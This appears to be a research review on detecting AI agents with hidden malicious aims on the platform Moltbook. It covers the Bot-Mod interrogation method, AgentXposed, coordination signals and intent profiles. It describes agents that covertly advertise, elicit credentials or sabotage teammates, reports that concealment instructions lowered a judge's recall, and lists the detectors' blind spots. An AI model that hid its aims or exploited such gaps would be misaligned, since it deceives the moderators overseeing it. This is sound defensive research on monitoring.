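A classifier trained on collected data learns each topic's base rate, the share of its comments that are malicious, from that data, and nobody can then update that rate separately. Topics on Moltbook can change in a week. *Form Without Function* reports that the share of cryptocurrency posts in m/general rose from 15.1% to 53.1% when the platform introduced a verification puzzle and relaxed its rules on following other agents on 25 February 2026. The malicious share within each topic almost certainly changed too. It is better to train on data in which every topic has the same share of malicious comments, so that the classifier learns only from the rest of the comment, and to supply each topic's base rate from a recent labelled sample. The moderator can then also decide how much weight to give the base rate, since relying on topic concentrates false flags on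 honest agents who discuss money.

The objection is stronger for spam, because Molt-Intent defines spam as content unrelated to the community. Whether a comment is spam therefore depends on how its topic relates to the community where it is posted. A dataset might contain equal numbers of four kinds of comment: coin offers in m/crypto, hotel tips in m/travel, coin offers in m/travel and hotel tips in m/crypto. If the last two are spam, neither the topic nor the community's name alone predicts the label better than chance, but together they predict it perfectly. Removing topic words to prevent shortcuts would also remove the evidence needed to identify spam.

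A swap test shows whether a classifier uses the relation between a comment and its surroundings. The builder keeps the comment but replaces the community's name and the post's title, for example moving a coin offer from m/crypto to m/travel. A classifier that uses the relation should give the offer a higher spam score in m/travel, while one that reacts only to the mention of coins will give it the same score in both communities. No agent produced these combinations, so the test can show what the classifier responds to but not how accurate it is.

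The classifiers that Al-Lawati and colleagues compared on Molt-Intent show little sign of using this relation. Except for the method that questions agents, each labelled at most 7% of spam agents as spam. They flagged about half of the spam agents as malicious but assigned them a different aim.

A classifier that did learn from Molt-Intent how comments relate to their community might do worse on Moltbook itself. Every persona in the dataset except the added spammers had to fit its community, so poor fit is an unusually good sign of spam there. On Moltbook, cryptocurrency accounts for only 23% of the content of m/crypto, and on average only 53% of an author's comments have the same topic label as the post they answer. Flagging comments that seem out of place would therefore catch many ordinary participants. A builder should measure how often benign comments in the target community fit poorly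 before using fit as evidence.

### From patterns of results to conclusions

The handicapped classifiers, the count of community names, the swap test and the held-out agent models need only the existing Molt-Intent comments. Paraphrases need a second model and some hours of reading. Crossed sets, matched pairs and new persona writers need new comments. Matched pairs are probably the best use of a limited budget because they cover features that nobody listed in advance. In the table, "readers" are people who judge the same comments without seeing the labels. More than one row can apply to the same classifier.

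| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Good in seen communities, poor in unseen ones, while a reference classifier holds steady | It learned features of the training communities, such as their topics |
| Good in unseen communities, about 50% accurate with equal cells of topic and intent | It learned a topic shortcut that the unseen communities share |
| Good with equal cells, poor on a new agent model or after paraphrase, while readers do as well as before | It learned how particular models write |
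| Good on new agent models, poor with a new persona writer, while readers do as well as before | It learned one writer's idea of a malicious agent |
| Good on ordinary tests, about 50% on matched pairs that readers can rank | It learned something that accompanies the aim in the data, not the aim |
| Good on matched pairs, but flags agents with harmless secrets equally often | It learned to detect concealment |
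| Low FPR in general, high FPR on benign comments about scams and credentials | It learned the vocabulary of attacks |
| Spam score rises when a comment moves to a community where it doesn't belong | It uses the relation between comment and community, which is legitimate evidence |
| Poor only on an intent type absent from training | It learned the signs of the aims it was shown, and needs examples of the new one |
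| Poor on matched pairs that readers can't rank either | The comments contain too little evidence to judge the classifier |
| Good on all of these tests | It responds to evidence of intent, at least for the models, writers and aims tested |

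## Evidence beyond the comment, from questioning the agent to reading its history

When careful readers can't tell which comment in a matched pair came from the malicious agent, a better comment classifier won't help, and a moderator needs evidence beyond the comment. For the wallet reply, the moderator could ask the agent how it came to mention Pinemark, read its earlier comments, check whether other accounts praise Pinemark at the same times, or find out how people in m/crypto normally recommend things. Of these methods, only questioning has been tested in published work on detecting the intent of comments from unseen communities. It helped there, but less than in communities seen during training.

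### How Bot-Mod questions an agent

Al-Lawati and colleagues created Molt-Intent to test Bot-Mod, a system that estimates which of the five intent types fits an agent. Bot-Mod gives each type a probability based on the agent's comment, asks the agent up to three questions, and revises the probabilities after each answer.

Bot-Mod gets its starting probabilities, called the prior, from one call to Qwen3-8B. The prompt contains the comment, the post's title and the community's name, with a request for the most likely intent. Bot-Mod uses the probability the model gave each of the five possible answers, not the answer itself. It flattens these probabilities with the temperature described earlier, so that no intent starts out almost certain.

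Bot-Mod draws its questions from a bank of twelve, with four wordings for each of three interviewing techniques. It picks one wording for each technique at random. It first asks about something the agent is unlikely to have prepared for, such as how the agent chose where to reply and what it did next. It then asks for details that a moderator could check, such as the exact links the agent has shared and the threads it posted them in. Last, it uses the Scharff technique, confidently stating that the agent is serving some goal outside the discussion and inviting the agent to correct the claim.

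Bot-Mod doesn't ask a model whether the answer sounds honest. Instead, it gives the moderator model a prompt that casts it as an agent in the same community with a particular goal, such as steering people towards a product without appearing promotional. The prompt continues with the comment, the question and the real agent's answer. The model generates nothing. Bot-Mod only reads how probable the model found each token of the answer, and it repeats this for all five goals. If the answer is more probable than usual under the promotional goal and less probable than usual under the sincere one, promotion gains. In symbols,

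*P*ₖ(*t*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) × exp(β[ℓₖ(*t*)/*n*ₖ − μ(*t*)]).

Here *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) and *P*ₖ(*t*) are the probabilities of intent type *t* before and after answer number *k*. ℓₖ(*t*) is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the goal for *t*, and *n*ₖ is the answer's length in tokens, so ℓₖ(*t*)/*n*ₖ is an average per token. μ(*t*) is the usual value of that average for the same technique and goal, estimated from the training data. Subtracting it prevents a goal from gaining probability just because its description makes every answer look probable. The weight β sets how much an answer counts, and ∝ means that the five results are rescaled to add up to one.

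After each answer, Bot-Mod adds up the probabilities of the four malicious types. It stops when this total or the probability of organic contribution reaches 98%, or after three questions. If the malicious total is at least 50%, it flags the agent and names the most probable malicious type.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the comment alone makes the wallet agent look slightly more likely to be benign than malicious. Bot-Mod asks the agent how it chose the thread, and the agent says it looks for posts about lost access and suggests a recovery option. The log-probabilities below are invented, but β is 15.4, the value Al-Lawati and colleagues fitted.

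| Intent type | Before | Average per token | Usual average | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 55% | −1.30 | −1.25 | 0.46 | 29% |
| Subtle promotion | 25% | −1.18 | −1.22 | 1.85 | 52% |
| Narrative pushing | 5% | −1.27 | −1.26 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Elicitation | 5% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Spam | 10% | −1.25 | −1.24 | 0.86 | 10% |

For promotion, the average is 0.04 above its usual value, and exp(15.4 × 0.04) is 1.85. Multiplying by the earlier 25% gives 0.46. The five products add up to 0.89, so the new probability of promotion is 0.46/0.89, or 52%. The malicious total has risen from 45% to 71% (before rounding), which would now put the agent on the malicious side of the threshold.

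The answer quadrupled the odds of promotion relative to organic contribution. Without the averaging, the same 0.09 difference per token over a 200-token answer would have multiplied those odds by about 66 million, because every token would have counted as independent evidence. With β at 15.4, an answer of any length counts as much as 15.4 tokens would.

Two more answers as informative as this one would bring the malicious total to 97%, just below the 98% stopping level. In practice, Bot-Mod asks 2.9 questions on average, and only about a fifth of its interrogations reach that level. Its verdict is right in 93% of those, so its probabilities are still somewhat overconfident.

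### Results on comments

Al-Lawati and colleagues summarise performance with a composite score,

composite = (binary F1)^0.7 × (intent-type F1)^0.3.

Binary F1 measures the decision to flag. Intent-type F1 is the macro-F1 over intent types, calculated only on malicious comments that the method flagged. A method that flags the right agents but misidentifies their intent therefore loses points, though fewer than one that flags the wrong agents.

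| Method | Communities | Composite | Binary F1 | Intent-type F1 | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | Seen | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.689 | 14.6% | 67% |
| Bot-Mod | Unseen | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.638 | 10.7% | 58% |
| Zero-shot | Seen | 0.527 | 0.544 | 0.490 | 7.7% | 41% |
| Zero-shot | Unseen | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.429 | 12.6% | 49% |
| BERT | Seen | 0.502 | 0.558 | 0.392 | 12.0% | 45% |
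| BERT | Unseen | 0.453 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 12.8% | 36% |

(The recall column is calculated from the others and the base rate.)

Of these methods, only Bot-Mod has a higher binary F1 than a program that flags every comment. It finds more malicious comments than the zero-shot prompt in both seen and unseen communities. It also wrongly flags fewer benign comments in the unseen communities, but in the seen ones its false positive rate is nearly twice the zero-shot prompt's.

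Bot-Mod's recall drops by nine points in new communities, about as much as BERT's, but its FPR also drops, so it flags fewer comments overall. Under the earlier assumption of two normal curves, Bot-Mod's AUC is about 0.85 in both seen and new communities, whereas BERT's fell. If that estimate is roughly right, Bot-Mod ranks comments from new communities almost as well as those from familiar ones, and a lower threshold would recover much of the lost recall.

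If 1% of the comments in a new community were malicious, Bot-Mod would flag about 18 benign comments for every malicious one it caught. The zero-shot prompt and BERT would do worse, but a moderator still couldn't let Bot-Mod remove comments on its own.

### What the questions add

Al-Lawati and colleagues also scored Bot-Mod's calibrated prior alone, because some of Bot-Mod's advantage could come from the prior instead of the questions. On comments, adding the questions raised the composite score by 0.177 in seen communities and 0.121 in unseen ones. On posts, where the text reveals more about intent, the gains were only 0.085 and 0.040.

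The results for posts and comments combined show a different kind of gain in unseen communities. In this table, "Judge" is a language model that reads the same questions and answers as Bot-Mod and names the intent.

| Method | Communities | Composite | Binary F1 | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | Seen | 0.610 | 0.659 | 6.6% | 53% |
| Bot-Mod | Seen | 0.736 | 0.751 | 9.1% | 67% |
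| Judge | Seen | 0.655 | 0.702 | 14.0% | 64% |
| Prior alone | Unseen | 0.604 | 0.662 | 12.2% | 57% |
| Bot-Mod | Unseen | 0.684 | 0.699 | 7.0% | 58% |
| Judge | Unseen | 0.661 | 0.742 | 15.4% | 70% |

In the seen communities, the questions helped Bot-Mod find many more malicious agents. In the unseen ones, they hardly changed recall but cut the false positive rate from 12.2% to 7.0%. Questioning there mostly cleared benign agents wrongly marked as suspicious under the prior, which is useful because wrongly flagged agents are the main problem when malicious comments are rare. It also helped Bot-Mod identify agents' aims there, raising intent-type F1 from 0.487 to 0.650.

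The choice of questions matters a good deal. When random questions replaced the bank, the composite was 0.637 in seen communities and 0.601 in unseen ones, so the random questions added nothing to the prior in unseen communities. Leaving out the question about process lowered the composite by 0.044 in seen communities and 0.031 in unseen ones, and leaving out the Scharff claim lowered it by 0.053 and 0.035. Leaving out the request for checkable details made no measurable difference.

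It is too early to drop that request. The test agents saw only the comment under review, so they had no earlier links or threads to report, and Bot-Mod never compares an answer with the platform's records. A moderator on Moltbook could make that comparison and catch an agent that falsely denied ever sharing a Pinemark link.

The evidence from questioning also varies with the agent's aim. Spammers' answers revealed their intent most clearly. Bot-Mod correctly identified 30% of the spam agents as spammers in the seen communities and 21% in the unseen ones, far more than any other method. Elicitation was the hardest aim to detect. Those agents' answers carried little evidence in the seen communities and pointed slightly in the wrong direction in the unseen ones, which is a serious gap because these agents are looking for keys and passwords.

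### A judge that reads the same answers

In unseen communities, Bot-Mod's lead over the judge (0.684 against 0.661) is within the margin of error. The judge has a higher binary F1 because it catches 70% of malicious agents, compared with 58% for Bot-Mod, but it wrongly flags more than twice as many benign ones. If 1% of agents were malicious, the judge would produce about 22 false flags for each malicious agent it caught, and Bot-Mod about 12.

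It would be fairer to compare the likelihood scores and the judge at the same FPR. Al-Lawati and colleagues report Bot-Mod's recall at several lower thresholds. In unseen communities it was 67% at an FPR of 9.4% and 80% at 21.2%, which suggests about 73% at the judge's FPR of 15.4%. So the likelihood scores are probably at least as informative as the judge's reading, and the judge's F1 is better because it flags more often.

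Still, questioning helps with or without likelihood scoring. When the zero-shot prompt included the questions and answers as well as the original text, its composite score in unseen communities rose from 0.600 to 0.658, most of the way to Bot-Mod's score. But its false positive rate nearly doubled, from 9.2% to 18.2%. Self-refine, which reconsiders its first verdict, wrongly flagged 70% of benign agents when given the same material. Perhaps models treat the questioning itself as evidence of bad intent.

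The judge is also easier to deceive. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested this by adding one general sentence to the malicious agents' instructions about hiding their aim from a moderator. The judge's recall fell by 11 points in seen communities and 13 in unseen ones, while Bot-Mod's rose by 3 and 4. Their explanation is that an agent that abruptly protests its innocence sounds less like an ordinary participant. A single sentence is a weak test, though, and the result is little evidence of how either method would perform against an operator who has put real effort into the agent's cover story.

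### AgentXposed and the simulated recruiters

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier interrogation method, AgentXposed, for teams of agents working on a shared task. One agent secretly sabotages the work, for example by steering the others to a different coding problem from the one they were given, or by insisting on endless checks. AgentXposed combines a questionnaire on the six HEXACO personality traits with the Reid technique, a form of police interrogation, and monitors how the agents behave towards each other.

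For Molt-Intent, Al-Lawati and colleagues kept the published questioning prompts. A judge model scores the comment on the six traits, asks the agent three questions of its own, and rescores the agent after each answer. It flags the agent if the scores move by more than one point out of ten on average. On comments, this method had a binary F1 of 0.504 in seen communities and 0.500 in unseen ones. The false positive rates were 26% and 28%, respectively, and recall was about 45% in both.

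The results hold up in new communities, but they were weak to begin with. A shift in apparent personality is only loosely connected to having a hidden aim, and a benign agent may also sound different when accused. The comparison is also a little unfair to AgentXposed, because a single comment contains no teamwork to monitor. Xie and colleagues report that the full method works well against saboteurs on six sets of tasks, including mathematics and programming, but these tests involve no online communities.

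Bot-Mod did better on SE-VSim, the simulated LinkedIn chats that Kumarage and colleagues created. The published dataset lacks the attackers' prompts, so Al-Lawati and colleagues reconstructed them from the paper and ran them on their three small models. Without recalibration, Bot-Mod had a binary F1 of 0.844 on opening messages and 0.892 on third messages. AgentXposed scored about 0.80 on each. Flagging every item would score the same if two thirds of them are malicious, as in the original dataset.

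This is a harder transfer than from m/crypto to m/travel, because the platform and the style of conversation both change. But the aim is always to extract information, which is on Bot-Mod's list, so the test doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar aim. Bot-Mod does surprisingly well here, given that elicitation is its weakest type on Molt-Intent. This is possibly because the malicious prompts in SE-VSim also specify an aggressive and stealthy character, which could show in the agent's answers whatever its aim.

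### Which model asks, and what it costs

Bot-Mod's low false positive rate depends heavily on the moderator model. Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with two other small models and recalibrated each on the training data. The results cover posts and comments.

| Moderator model | Composite, seen | Composite, unseen | FPR, seen | FPR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.735 | 0.684 | 9% | 7% |
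| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.681 | 0.665 | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.738 | 0.712 | 35% | 40% |

Mistral has the best composite score of the moderators in both tests, but it wrongly flags two out of five benign agents in new communities, which would make it useless on a real platform. Because of F1, the composite score penalizes false flags only lightly when nearly half the test comments are malicious, so it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

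It is unclear why the models differ so much. All three also served as agents, so each moderator scored some answers written by the same model. Breaking the FPR down by agent model would show whether moderators misread answers from models other than their own. This matters because a platform doesn't know which model an agent runs on.

Each interrogation takes about 18 calls to the moderator model. The figures are consistent with one call for the prior and six for each question, including five to score the answer under the five goals. Interrogating agents about all 19 million Moltbook comments that Garcia and colleagues analysed would take over 340 million calls, and the agents' owners would also have to pay for answering.

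A moderator who only needs to know whether to flag an agent can skip most of the questions, since the later ones mainly help identify the agent's aim. When Al-Lawati and colleagues lowered the stopping level from 98% to 85%, Bot-Mod asked about one question per agent instead of three. In unseen communities, binary F1 stayed at 0.699 and the false positive rate fell slightly, to 6.5%. In seen communities, F1 fell from 0.751 to 0.732.

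Another way to save compute is to question only the agents that a lightweight classifier has already flagged. But the classifier's recall then limits the recall of the whole system. If the zero-shot prompt were used as the classifier, about half of the malicious comments in unseen communities would never lead to a question, however good the interrogation was.

### When questioning can't work

Questioning only works if the agent answers. In the experiments it always answered immediately, but Moltbook agents act when their timers wake them. This happens every 30 minutes if they follow the platform's current advice, and every four hours or more in the early setup that *The Moltbook Illusion* describes. At one question per visit, an interrogation could take from an hour and a half to half a day. The platform would also need a rule for agents that don't answer, some of which will be benign agents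 with a broken connection or an owner who has switched them off.

The system that answers the questions must be the one that posted the comment. Al-Lawati and colleagues guarantee this by putting each question to the same model with the same system prompt. On a real platform, an answer doesn't prove where it came from. If somebody else had used the agent's access key to post the comment, the questions would reach an agent that knew nothing about it. Its honest answers might then clear an account that somebody else was using.

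Bot-Mod can also identify an agent's aim only if it is among the five on the list, because the probabilities always add up to one over those five. An agent might try to make others waste money on needless computation, which none of the malicious types describes. Bot-Mod would still assign it whichever type fitted the answers best, and would flag the agent unless that type was organic contribution. Nobody has measured how often it gets such cases right.

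Questioning an agent weakens the argument that private instructions make intent unknowable, because the moderator no longer has to rely only on a comment that two agents with different intents could both have written. But those two agents could also give the same answers. The agents tested ran on small models, and more capable ones may be better at answering as a sincere participant would.

### Reading an account's history

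An agent's earlier comments can reveal a pattern that a single comment can't. Suppose 1% of agents are covert advertisers, and a mention of Pinemark is twice as likely in an advertiser's comment as in anyone else's. One mention is weak evidence, but ten independent mentions would multiply the odds of advertising by 1,024 and raise its probability from 1% to 91%.

The mentions are not independent, though, because a sincere agent whose owner uses Pinemark will bring it up every time somebody loses a phone. Its history will look much like the advertiser's. History is more useful where repetition is the offence, as with spam, or where an agent's behaviour changes, for instance when it starts mentioning a product after weeks of friendly comments that mention none.

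No published study has tested whether an agent's history reveals the intent of its comments in unseen communities. Al-Lawati and colleagues used histories to make their list of aims but left using histories for moderation to future work. Molt-Intent couldn't support such a test, since it seems to contain just one post and one comment from each agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* uses an agent's posting history for a different purpose, to tell whether a person was prompting it by hand. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals. The study measures regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the mean interval. Intervals of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give about 0.05, while intervals of 0.1, 0.5 and 11.4 hours, which have the same mean, give well over 1. The study classifies agents with values below 0.5 as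 autonomous and treats values above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the autonomous range, 36.8% in the human range, and the rest in between. The other agents in the data, about 14,000, had posted too little to classify, and a moderator would have the same problem with any new account.

The main check on the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The study presents this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts. But the shutdown alone would make an agent that had posted every four hours look irregular, since ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of variation of 1.5. Unless the calculation excluded that gap, the check is much weaker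 than it looks.

Even a perfect measure of human prompting wouldn't measure malice, because a covert advertiser can run on a timer and an owner who tells an agent to post a poem has done nothing wrong. The study found more promotional and task-like wording among irregular agents, but the relation was weak. In the most regular group, 1.0% of agents scored high for such wording, compared with 5.5% in the most irregular group, so nearly all the irregular agents would be false positives. The study also didn't test the measure separately on unseen communities.

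### Coordination between accounts

An operator who runs several agents may leave traces in how the agents act together. *The Moltbook Illusion* found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of all comments in its data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all of their activity fell on a single day. This pattern is hard to explain without a shared script. A classifier that reads one comment at a time would have none of this evidence.

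Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for such patterns across 30 days of Moltbook, with 11,874 agents and 101,500 comments. By their main definition, a coordination episode occurs when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes around posts, lasting four minutes on average, but only 13 around comments. (The average comment episode has 4.15 agents, which can't be right if the minimum is five.)

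Coordinated posts received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without coordination. Part of that difference follows from the definition, because a post needs at least five quick reactions to count as coordinated, and those reactions are included in the five-day total. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much further attention coordination attracts.

Five agents can also arrive together without any plan, because they wake on timers and read the same feed. A popular post may draw hundreds of them. Mukherjee and colleagues say that coordination doesn't prove malicious intent. Their labels for suspicious activity combine such bursts of arrivals with Moltbook's own spam flags, which nobody has checked by hand. The researchers don't treat the remaining agents as verified benign.

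Links between agents through a shared owner also need careful interpretation. One X account in the data is connected to 2,328 agents, a fifth of the total, because it belongs to Moltbook's creator, who set up many agents to test and maintain the platform. A detector that treated owning many agents as a sign of manipulation would flag these agents first.

Mukherjee and colleagues train no detector on their *MoltGraph* dataset, so there is no result for unseen communities, though they recommend testing future detectors on them. Coordination doesn't depend on vocabulary, so it may carry over from m/crypto to m/travel better than word-based cues do. But the median reply took 7 minutes in "announcements", 52 minutes in "general" and about 20 hours in "crypto". Five comments within ten minutes would be ordinary in "announcements" and remarkable in "crypto", so a threshold based on a fixed time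 window needs adjusting for each community, as a text classifier's threshold does.

For now, these signals are probably better for deciding which agents to question than for judging their intent. Suppose that selecting comments by repetition and coordination raised the malicious share from 1% to 10%. If Bot-Mod kept the recall and false positive rate it had on comments in unseen communities, its precision would rise from about 5% to 37%. This selection would miss agents that act alone and infrequently.

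### Describing the context

A moderator can also give the classifier a better description of what is normal where the comment appears. The closest evidence comes from *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), though it covers requests that an agent receives from people or documents, not comments that an agent writes. The classifier labels each request as benign, outside the agent's job, a deliberate attempt to misuse the agent, or an attack. The right label depends on the agent, since analysing a malicious prompt is normal work for a security assistant but not for a travel planner.

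The researchers set the labels for 887 requests to 35 invented agents, then had a language model write the text of each request. They then gave the same classifier different amounts of background.

| Background given to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Company policies, role description and the agent's settings | 45% |
| A structured profile made from the same documents | 79% |

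The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and limits. All of this information is already in the documents, yet adding the profile improved results by 34 points, with a 95% interval of 29.5 to 39.0 when the researchers resampled whole agents. Most of the improvement was in recognising harmless requests that fell outside the agent's job, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

The gain may be smaller with real data. According to the paper, the same model, MAI-Thinking-1, checked the generated requests and extracted the profiles, so the profiles may suit the labels unusually well. Copty and colleagues also tried the idea on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark that records what agents did after reading documents containing hidden instructions. The AUC for detecting successful attacks was 0.949 with a profile and 0.897 with the raw settings. The improvement is clear, but it comes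 from only four agents. Neither experiment involved communities.

The defender in this study owns the agent and knows its purpose, but a moderator on Moltbook would have to rely on what the operator discloses. Most agents' profile descriptions are missing or too short to be useful, and an operator who uses an agent to advertise covertly is unlikely to disclose it.

A moderator can, however, describe the community. A profile of m/travel could state what members discuss, whether they recommend products to each other, how they disclose an interest, and which requests for information are routine. Molt-Intent's methods receive only the community's name, so they must infer the rest. Nobody has tested whether such profiles help detect the intent of comments, but the experiment would require only one page of text for each of the six unseen communities and a second run of the zero-shot prompt, with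 no labelled comments from those communities.
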